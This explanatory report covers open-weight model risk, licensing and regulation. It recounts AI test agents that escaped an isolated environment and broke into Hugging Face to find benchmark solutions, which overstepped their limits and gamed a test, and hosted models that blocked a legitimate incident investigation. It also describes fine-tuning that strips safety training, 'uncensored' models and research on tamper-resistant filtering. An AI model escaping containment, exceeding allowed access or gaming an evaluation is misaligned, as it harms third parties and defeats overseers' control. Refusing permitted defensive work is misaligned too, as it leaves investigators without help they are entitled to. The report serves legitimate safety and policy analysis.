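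Comparing each new open model only with the one before it can hide a growing risk. If each model is two points better at a dangerous task than the last, every release looks harmless, but ten releases add 20 points. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the total increase from time to time, as well as each step.

Marginal risk can also change while the model stays the same. If DNA synthesis companies check every order for dangerous sequences, a model's advice is less useful to an attacker. A model that is too risky to release one year could therefore be acceptable the next, or the reverse if defences get worse.

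### Why a release is hard to reverse

A developer can suspend the account of someone who misuses a closed model, or withdraw the model, but neither step affects copies of an open model that people have downloaded. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that this makes every check before release more important. Waiting to release the weights also leaves a developer more choice, because it can publish them later but can't take them back once they are published.

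The developer can't see how people use the downloaded model, so it can't notice a pattern of abuse or trace an attack to a user. It can look only for indirect signs, such as abuse of its own hosted service or the modified versions that people publish. Companies that host a model can add hidden marks to its output to show that a machine produced it, but someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave them out.

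Flaws are also harder to fix in open models. A company can correct a hosted model for every customer at once. The developer of an open model can publish a better version, but people who built on the old one have to switch themselves, and many never will. A flaw in a popular base model may pass to thousands of derivatives.

### How safeguards weaken

Developers of hosted models usually train them to refuse harmful requests and run separate programs on their own servers to check users' requests and the models' answers. Those programs aren't part of the weights, so someone who downloads a model gets only the protection added by training, which further training can weaken.

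According to Tse and colleagues, fine-tuning can accidentally erode a model's refusals, even when the datasets are common and harmless. For example, OpenThinker3-7B gave harmful answers far more often than the model it was fine-tuned from. A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service may not notice the change unless it tests for it.

Some people deliberately weaken models' safeguards and publish the result. On Hugging Face's trending page of 28 October 2026, four of the 30 models had "uncensored" or a similar label in their names. One, an image generator, had 2.18 million downloads in the previous 30 days, and another, a version of Qwen3.8-27B, had 1.73 million. The other two had about 27,000 and 9,000. Download counts are an imperfect measure of use, and a label doesn't prove that a model will answer everything.

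The counts also don't show what people want these models for. Many probably want to write violent or sexual fiction, study computer viruses or avoid needless refusals. But the models make misuse easier for people with little skill. As Tse and colleagues point out, an expert team can remove a model's safeguards once and republish the model, and then ordinary users only have to download it. The hardware needed to run the largest models remains an obstacle.

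### OpenAI's worst-case tests

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could. Other developers had mostly reported how often their released models refused harmful requests, which shows little about how dangerous a determined person could make a model by modifying it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test, which assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

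They first trained a version that almost never refused requests and found that it could keep its general abilities. They then trained one version on biology tasks, with access to a web browser, and another on problems from hacking contests. They compared these with three open models, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", its label for a model that could, among other things, meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat.

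One test asked for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the specially trained version beat the experts' score of about 20%. The gain came partly from new training and partly from knowledge the released version already had but refused to give. On a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the trained version scored below the experts' 54%.

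The trained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more. On those, the model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a browser.

Extra training hardly improved gpt-oss at hacking. Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 hacking contest problems, but every version still scored no better than o3. No model, including o3, carried out a whole attack on a simulated computer network without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional-level problems. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but would probably attract attention on somebody else's live system.

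OpenAI judged the marginal risk to be small and released gpt-oss. The comparison with other open models probably overstates the marginal risk, because the researchers didn't give those models the same extra training. But they may have underestimated gpt-oss's absolute capabilities, because their training data was limited, their harness was simple, and they didn't try restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI was also testing a product it wanted to release, although SecureBio's tests provided an outside check.

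*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* notes that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. The best models scored within five points of the estimated score of human experts. An open model that adds little to what other open models offer can still release abilities that closed developers keep behind safeguards.

The hacking results are also out of date. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues rated the hacking ability of every model they tested well below "High". By 2026, Kimi K3 could complete about half the steps of a simulated attack on a company network. Developers would have to repeat the tests for each new model, and Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small advances could reach a dangerous level without any obvious jump.

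### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, so that attackers have no hidden knowledge to bring back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn from trillions of fragments of text.

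When training gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the text it used from several biology datasets. But gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. Halving the text may have made little difference because the same facts appear in many documents.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried a much stricter filter in *Deep Ignorance*. The team, from EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, varying mainly what they left out of the training data.

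The filter first searched each document for terms common in papers on dangerous biology and flagged any document with two or more. Nearly 92% of the pretraining documents had fewer and were kept without further checks. A small language model could then check the flagged documents and return harmless ones to the training data, which used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped this second check and removed every flagged document, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage.

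The researchers measured the effect of filtering with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. They also made a version in which the model couldn't compare the choices, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Filtering didn't measurably lower the models' scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

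The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge with further training. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, typically fail within a few hundred training steps. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of relevant text. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't weaken the protection from filtering at all, though it quickly undid the other safeguards in the study. Filtering may therefore be especially useful against accidental damage to safeguards.

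Filtering can't stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, helped. But none of the models withstood further training combined with a supplied passage. The researchers point out that anyone who can find the right passage could also read it without a model, so the marginal risk in such cases may be low.

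They also tried mixing false information about dangerous biology into the training data, expecting it to make the models even less useful to an attacker. It didn't reliably help and often raised the models' scores.

All these results come from one subject and from small models that weren't competitive even in 2025. The strict filter also removes a lot of legitimate biology, which could harm a model in ways the tests missed. Filtering seems to work for precise facts but not for general behaviour such as writing abusive text. It would probably work less well against hacking, which depends largely on ordinary programming knowledge that developers want their models to have.

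### How long the protection lasts

Later studies confirm that filtering outlasts other safeguards but show that it doesn't make a model safe from a determined attacker. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, in nine ways and found that defences added after pretraining largely failed. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) calls filtering the safer option for now, mainly because the alternatives are weak.

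O'Brien and colleagues admitted that 10,000 steps is not much training. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) treat those 10,000 steps as the most an attacker would need to restore the lost knowledge. They calculate that this would take about 10 hours on one data-centre GPU and cost $50 at $5 an hour.

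This price applies only if the attacker already has suitable training data. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. An attacker who has to assemble it needs money and expertise, and may already know much of what they could learn from the model. The amount and quality of data they would need are unknown.

Maiwald and colleagues also tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters and removed viral proteins from the training data. The larger models lost more of their ability with viral proteins, and performance on other proteins hardly changed. However, most of the loss was in one family of viruses.

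Further training on the removed proteins restored nearly all the lost performance. This cost between $47 and $79 for the largest model. Under the same assumptions, the cost comes to about $15 for a model with 650 million parameters, and it was negligible for the smallest. The cost rises with model size, but it would probably remain tiny compared with the cost of building a large model.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) reported a method that lasts longer. The researchers filtered the data and also trained the model throughout pretraining to be worse at the unwanted subject, using general medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. At one billion parameters, restoring the medical knowledge to the level of an unfiltered model took more than 20 times as much text as it did after filtering alone. If the same ratio applied to the models in *Deep Ignorance*, the computing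 cost would rise from about $50 to $1,000. That might deter a casual user but not an organised group, unless the group also struggled to find 20 times as much data.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists how well these protections work in practice as a major gap in the evidence. Researchers can test only the attacks they think of, so a model that passes their tests may still be vulnerable to others.

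### What is known about actual misuse

An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research that found numerous open-weight models fine-tuned to perform harmful tasks or disable safeguards. This shows that people make and share such models, but not how often anyone uses them to cause harm.

Well-documented attacks are scarcer. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that used an open Qwen model to write commands for searching infected computers. The malware reached the model through Hugging Face's hosted service, so its access could be cut off. That wouldn't have been possible if the attackers had run the model themselves. The next month, the security company ESET announced that it had found ransomware that used the smaller gpt-oss model on the victim's machine, but this was a prototype by researchers at New York University.

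There is little public evidence of attackers using agents built on open models in 2026, and the best-documented agent attack of the year came from closed models. This is only weak evidence that such misuse is rare. Developers of closed models can see abuse on their own servers and publish reports. Nobody can monitor downloaded models in the same way, and the victim of an attack often can't tell which model the attacker used. Counts of known incidents will therefore make closed models look worse, relative to open ones, than they are.

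### What people gain from open weights

Privacy is the simplest benefit, especially for hospitals and law firms with confidential records. People can also use an open model without a reliable internet connection, or fine-tune it for a language that large developers neglect.

Open models are often much cheaper too. According to 凤凰网's account of Hugging Face's autumn report, GLM-5.2 beat Claude Fable 5 in a test of designing web pages from a single request. Its list price was $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Claude. The saving on a whole task can be smaller, because some models use more tokens than others for the same work. On DeepSWE, GLM-5.3 cost about 30% as much as Claude Fable 5.

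These advantages have brought open models into ordinary business use. By June 2026, they handled nearly a third of AI requests on Vercel, a platform for running web applications, according to the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網.

Papers using only open models had a three-to-one lead at the latest NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML conferences, which suggests that researchers also depend on open weights. Some may have chosen open models because they were cheaper, but others need to examine or change a model's internal workings. Closed developers could give researchers that access, but they would then decide who gets it and what those researchers can study.

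This work includes safety research. Outsiders can check a developer's claims about an open model and simulate the attacks it will face. O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that others could study how filtering affects them internally. Much of the evidence that open models are hard to protect comes from researchers who could download and test them.

Open models can also help people defend themselves. Security staff can adapt a model to their own systems and use it to look for weaknesses. Tse and colleagues argue that this lowers the overall risk only if defenders improve faster than attackers, who can download the same models.

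### The July 2026 intrusion

Hugging Face needed such a model itself in July 2026, after AI agents broke into its systems. OpenAI was running the agents to test how well its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and had placed the agents in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. According to OpenAI's incident report, an internal research model did most of the damage, and the company's GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

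The agents got out on 8 July by exploiting a flaw in the software through which OpenAI supplied them with programs. They were trying to improve their score on a test, ExploitGym, and had concluded that Hugging Face might hold solutions to it. They broke into parts of the site between 11 and 13 July, using login details that people had accidentally exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

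Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the intruder reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company found no tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the only customer content affected was five datasets, which seemed to concern the test. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to the break-in the next day and announced on 21 July that it was responsible.

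To investigate the intrusion, Hugging Face had to examine more than 17,000 recorded actions. Its staff first sent the attacker's commands to leading closed models through their APIs. The providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable.

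Hugging Face then used its own machines to run a copy of GLM-5.2 that NVIDIA had quantised. The company finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days, and the stolen credentials in the records never left its systems. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to Forkast. At four bits each, these need at least 372 gigabytes of memory, so a small company couldn't expect to do the same on an ordinary computer.

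Supporters of open release can fairly point out that nobody outside OpenAI could download the research model that did most of the damage. Keeping weights private limits who can use a model, but the developer can still lose control of it. The case also shows that a downloaded model can be valuable to defenders when hosted models refuse legitimate work.

People who worry about open release can cite the same facts. GLM-5.2 helped because it would analyze real attack commands, and it would presumably have done the same for a criminal. OpenAI had records that let it identify its agents, reconstruct their actions and stop them, though slowly. If a stranger had run similar agents on downloaded weights, Hugging Face might never have found out who was responsible. When it first announced the attack, it didn't know whether the attacker was using an open or a closed model.

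The incident doesn't show that open models are safer than closed ones. It also provides little evidence about the safeguards on OpenAI's public products, because the agents ran without them. OpenAI says those safeguards would have detected the attack, but it hasn't had to prove this in a real incident. The case doesn't show that defenders always need open weights either, since closed developers could give trusted security teams a less restricted version if they arranged it before an emergency. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised other companies to have a suitable model ready on their own machines.

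### Amodei's worry and Delangue's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that developers will lose control of very powerful models if they release them openly, 鉅亨網 reported in July 2026. He told a US Senate committee in 2023 that a developer hosting a model can watch for misuse, cut off users and change what the model does, but loses all these options once it publishes the weights. He was mainly concerned about models more capable than those people could download at the time.

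Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, emphasises the danger of depending on a few companies and argues that businesses shouldn't hand their most important work to "black-box" APIs that they can't control. After the July intrusion, he blamed an engineering mistake, not open models. 陳's *Hugging Face執行長：中國AI靠開放權重模型領先 年底或反超美國* reports Delangue's view that closed models' safeguards restrict defenders. He believes open models should play the main part in defence because people can inspect them and run them privately. Both companies have a commercial interest in the argument, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Hugging Face depends on open ones.

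Delangue's argument about defence is stronger for hacking than for biology. A model that finds a flaw in a program can also help the program's owner fix it, sometimes within hours. If a model helped somebody create a dangerous virus, other people's access to that model would protect them much more slowly, because they would still have to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine or treatment. Amodei's worry is therefore most serious for models that could give substantial help with biological weapons. It is much less persuasive as an objection to releasing a model that fits on a laptop and contains little information beyond what is already in older models.

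## Licences, release choices and law

A developer can delay releasing a model, publish only part of it, limit who may download it, or use a licence to restrict what people do with it. Most of these measures become much weaker once outsiders have copies of the weights.

### Between full release and none

| Release choice | What outside developers can do | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
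| Gated download | Anything the weights and licence allow, once approved | Who gets the first copies |
| Delayed release | The same, but later | The date, and whether to release at all |
| Smaller versions first | Run, study and fine-tune the smaller models | The strongest model |
| Weights without data | Run, fine-tune, quantise and merge | The recipe for rebuilding the model |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Adapt the model and use the result through an API | The weights, the accepted training data and continued access |

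Gating a model works only if no approved user shares the files. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models only to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, someone had posted them publicly. On Hugging Face, the uploader of a gated model can approve each request by hand or let the site approve everyone who accepts the conditions. Automatic approval gives the uploader a list of users but keeps out almost nobody.

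Delaying the release of a model's weights gives the developer time to look for flaws and a period as the only seller. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. An eleven-day wait does outside developers little harm, but after six months a model could have lost most of its value to them, because better ones would probably be available.

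In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, smallest version first. It published four sizes between February and November, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and watched for misuse between releases. In August, before OpenAI had released the largest version, two graduate students published their own copy of it, made from OpenAI's description of its method. Releasing a model in stages gains time only if others can't build an equivalent sooner. Some companies now release a smaller model openly but never release their largest, so outsiders can develop methods on the smaller model but can't test them on the largest.

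Withholding the training data, as nearly all prominent developers do, gives no control over how people use the model.

Hosted fine-tuning leaves the developer with the most control. Customers can make the model better at their own task, but they can't inspect it, quantise it, merge it or keep it if the developer ends the service. The developer can also shut down a harmful fine-tuned model, but its checks on training data can fail to prevent one. In 2023, researchers at Princeton and elsewhere used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20.

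### Permissive and restrictive licences

The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the work as long as they keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 gives similar freedom, but it also grants permission to use the publisher's patents and requires people to mark the files they changed. Neither limits what the work may be used for. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, so a company can fine-tune it and sell the result without releasing the new weights.

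Meta's Llama licences ban a list of uses and require separate permission from Meta for any company that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. The OpenRAIL licences, which became popular with image generators in 2022, also ban certain uses. They let people share and sell modified versions as long as the same bans apply to those versions. These terms give a developer legal grounds to object to misuse, but honest users have to check every purpose against the banned uses. Somebody who merges two models has to follow both licences, which may conflict.

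Suppose a developer's licence bans the use of its model for medical advice. Ana fine-tunes the model and keeps the licence. Ben merges her version with another and labels the result Apache 2.0. Chloe quantises Ben's model, and a clinic downloads her copy and uses it to advise patients.

The developer first has to find out that the clinic is using the model, which is hard because the clinic runs it privately. It then has to prove that the clinic's copy descends from its own model, even though merging and quantisation have changed the weights and there may be no tag identifying the source. A contract normally binds only people who accepted it, and the clinic never saw the original terms. A copyright claim doesn't depend on acceptance, but courts haven't settled whether copyright protects weights at all, since a training program produces them. Ben, who broke the licence, may be anonymous and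 in another country.

Laufer and colleagues found that the licence changed in about 15% of the parent–child links they examined. If licences changed independently at that rate in each generation and the original was never restored, only 44% of models would still have it after five generations. Adapters and distilled student models further complicate enforcement because their files contain none of the original weights.

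Use restrictions in licences probably work best against large companies, which have lawyers, identifiable products and money to lose. They do little to deter criminals, who are already breaking more serious laws.

### What the EU excuses and still requires

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, wherever their developers are based. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Many of the small models on Hugging Face fall outside these rules. The model's provider, usually whoever developed it and put it on the EU market, must comply with them. If a developer uploads its model to a hub, the provider is the developer, not the hub.

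The table shows the main duties, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains them.

| Duty | Qualifying open model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Excused | Required |
| Documentation for companies building on the model | Excused | Required |
| An EU representative, for providers based elsewhere | Excused | Required |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | Required | Required |
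| A public summary of the training content | Required | Required |
| Notification, risk assessment, testing, incident reports and cybersecurity | Not required | Required |

To qualify as open, a model needs public weights, public information about its design and use, and a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it without paying. A research-only licence doesn't qualify, nor does one that requires extra permission above a certain number of users, so Llama's 700-million-user clause would disqualify it. Developers may gate access for security if they don't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. But if they collect applicants' personal details for commercial purposes, the Commission treats that like charging for the model.

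The Commission also accepts licence terms that ban seriously dangerous uses, if the bans are proportionate and based on objective criteria. The Open Source Initiative's software definition does not let a licence restrict any field of use. A licence that bans work on weapons could therefore count as open source under the AI Act but not under the older definition.

The Commission presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and it can designate other models too. A 27-billion-parameter model would need about 62 trillion tokens of training to reach that threshold, so most models that fit on a home computer are probably below it. The provider of a model above the threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission and may argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk.

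Some of these duties are hard to apply to open models. A provider can test a model before releasing it, but can't track incidents on other people's computers unless somebody reports them. The Commission can also order a provider to recall a model, but a provider couldn't fully recall an open one.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

Someone who modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification used more than a third as much computation as the original training.

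Take an invented example. Somebody fine-tunes a 27-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens. At six operations per parameter for each token, this takes:

6 × 27 × 10⁹ × 10⁸ = 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations

If the original training took 6 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold is a third of that, or 2 × 10²⁴. That is over 100,000 times what the fine-tuning took. She would have to train on about 12 trillion tokens to reach it.

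If she doesn't know how much computation was used to train the original model and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²³, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original is a systemic-risk model. The lower threshold is still about 2,000 times her total, and almost nobody who fine-tunes a model for Hugging Face will come near it. Quantising a model involves no training, so it doesn't count toward the threshold.

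A company might exceed the threshold. A Cursor employee's estimate for Composer 2 implies that Cursor's own training used about three times as much computation as the original model's training, or about nine times the threshold. Control over the weights can also matter, because the Commission may treat the original provider as the modifier when a customer fine-tunes a model through an API.

Someone who becomes a provider by modifying a model normally has to document only the changes and the new data. If it is a systemic-risk model, they also take on the systemic-risk duties. People who don't become providers can still have other duties under the Act, for instance if they build the model into a product.

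The computation test is easy to apply, but it doesn't measure how much a modification affects safety. Someone can remove a model's refusals with far less than a third of the original computation, so they would probably not become the provider of the uncensored version. The Commission could still decide that the change in systemic risk was significant, because the one-third figure is only an indication. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on how to interpret the Act.

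### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU AI Act's duties for providers of AI models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until a year later. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Fines for providers can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. The July 2026 amendments to the Act postponed rules for high-risk AI systems but did not roll back any already in force, according to the information site *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

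On 29 August, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. One set covered safety, including outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that they included Chinese companies.

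Releasing a model openly does not exempt its developer from publishing a summary, so some of the 30 may well publish open-weight models. The requests test whether the EU can get answers from a developer whose main presence in Europe is a Hugging Face page, but they don't establish that anyone broke the law. Deleting such a page would inconvenience users more than it would hurt a developer that earns nothing from the downloads.

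### The American debate over open weights

In July 2024, an agency of the US Commerce Department concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended monitoring the risks. A year later, the department had reportedly drafted rules to protect American supply chains from Chinese open models, but advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked the rules, according to Axios reporting cited in The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. Officials also considered putting Chinese developers on a sanctions list, issuing security warnings, and making American companies liable for the Chinese models they host.

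Kimi K3's release in July 2026 revived these ideas. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring advanced NVIDIA chips. Other supporters of restrictions cited possible hidden flaws in Chinese models. Dean W. Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that officials would rely on vague warnings: "You just create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off."

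Technology companies responded with an open letter against regulating open-weight models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it later. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that most of the companies behind the letter had business interests in open models. It also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, which were putting pressure on the two companies' prices. According to the same report, the White House preferred banning particular models to a general ban. 陳 reports that Delangue said the United States would cripple itself by restricting Chinese open models.

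On 4 August, White House officials told leading AI companies that the government's new testing programme wouldn't cover Chinese open-weight models, according to unnamed people familiar with the meeting cited in the Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The government hadn't published the framework. The article calls the exemption a setback for Amodei, who wanted mandatory safety reviews for both open and closed models.

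The exemption probably changed little. The programme was voluntary, so a Chinese developer could have ignored it anyway. The government can also download an open model and test it without permission, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. But it loses the chance to test before release, when the results could still affect the developer's decision.

In September, Mozilla wrote that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". That was accurate for a general ban on Chinese open models, but narrower restrictions continued. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government hadn't put Chinese open-model developers on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. Zhou describes a mix of government procurement bans, technical defences against distillation, and support for American open models. The National Law Review warns that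 companies handling export-controlled technology may also break the law by how they use a Chinese model.

On 16 November, the Trump administration issued rules against remote access to advanced American chips, to make it harder for Chinese developers to train their best models, according to the Associated Press (*Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access*, 2026). *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can work only at the right points, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Access to chips is one such point where a government can still act.

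The Commerce Department imposed its June order against Anthropic in an unpublished letter, and Claude Fable 5 was unavailable until 1 July. But a similar letter to Moonshot, or even to Hugging Face, couldn't disable the copies of Kimi K3 that people already have.

### What Hugging Face can remove

Hugging Face can disable a repository's files, delete the repository or suspend its owner. Among other things, its content rules ban malware, sexual material involving children, and sexual images of real people made without their consent. Users can report a repository, and copyright owners can ask the company to take files down. EU law requires hosting services like this one to accept reports of illegal content and to give uploaders reasons for removing their content.

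Hugging Face sometimes acts against legal but offensive models. In 2022, it restricted and then disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, which a YouTuber had fine-tuned on posts from a message board notorious for racism. But it allows many models whose makers have weakened the safeguards. It also decides how to calculate the trending score and which filters visitors see, so it can make a model much harder to find without removing it.

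A US rule that made hosts liable for Chinese models would give Hugging Face a strong reason to remove some of its most popular repositories. Chinese developers could still use ModelScope, and copies already downloaded would keep working. But many programs download models from Hugging Face by name, so the programs' maintainers would have to find another source and change their code.

### NVIDIA as the owner

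NVIDIA's planned purchase of Hugging Face would give control of these decisions to a company that sells the chips most people use to run the models. NVIDIA's competitors, such as AMD, also depend on the site. Clubic's *NVIDIA peut-il confisquer l’IA ?* reports that NVIDIA has promised users won't need its hardware.

NVIDIA could keep that promise and still gain an advantage. Hugging Face's libraries could support new NVIDIA chips first, or its pages could offer NVIDIA's hosting service as the default. NVIDIA could also learn from the site's private logs which models are gaining users and what hardware people run them on. Nobody has shown that NVIDIA plans to do any of this, and investigators haven't established a breach of competition law.

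Some of the concern comes from NVIDIA's record. *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025) reports that US officials asked in 2024 whether NVIDIA penalised customers who didn't use its chips exclusively. According to NDTV, the Justice Department's current investigation has also examined NVIDIA's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. Some AI specialists worried about losing access to that software, and NVIDIA promised to keep it open. NVIDIA is paying about 86 times Hugging Face's estimated annual revenue of $150 million, so it presumably values the site's place among developers more than its current sales.

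There are also good arguments for the sale. Storing and serving millions of models costs a lot, and NVIDIA can afford it. NVIDIA also has a commercial reason to keep the site open, since people who download more models tend to need more chips. Delangue says he approached Huang about a deal. If NVIDIA mistreated other companies, they could copy the openly licensed models to another hub and continue developing Hugging Face's open-source libraries without NVIDIA.

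Moving the files to a new hub would be relatively easy, but the hub would start without the likes, discussions and model family trees, and every program that looks for models on Hugging Face by default would need changing. Most of this dependence on Hugging Face existed before NVIDIA made its offer, and it would remain if regulators blocked the sale. Developers can reduce it by keeping their own copies of the models they rely on and publishing new ones on more than one hub.
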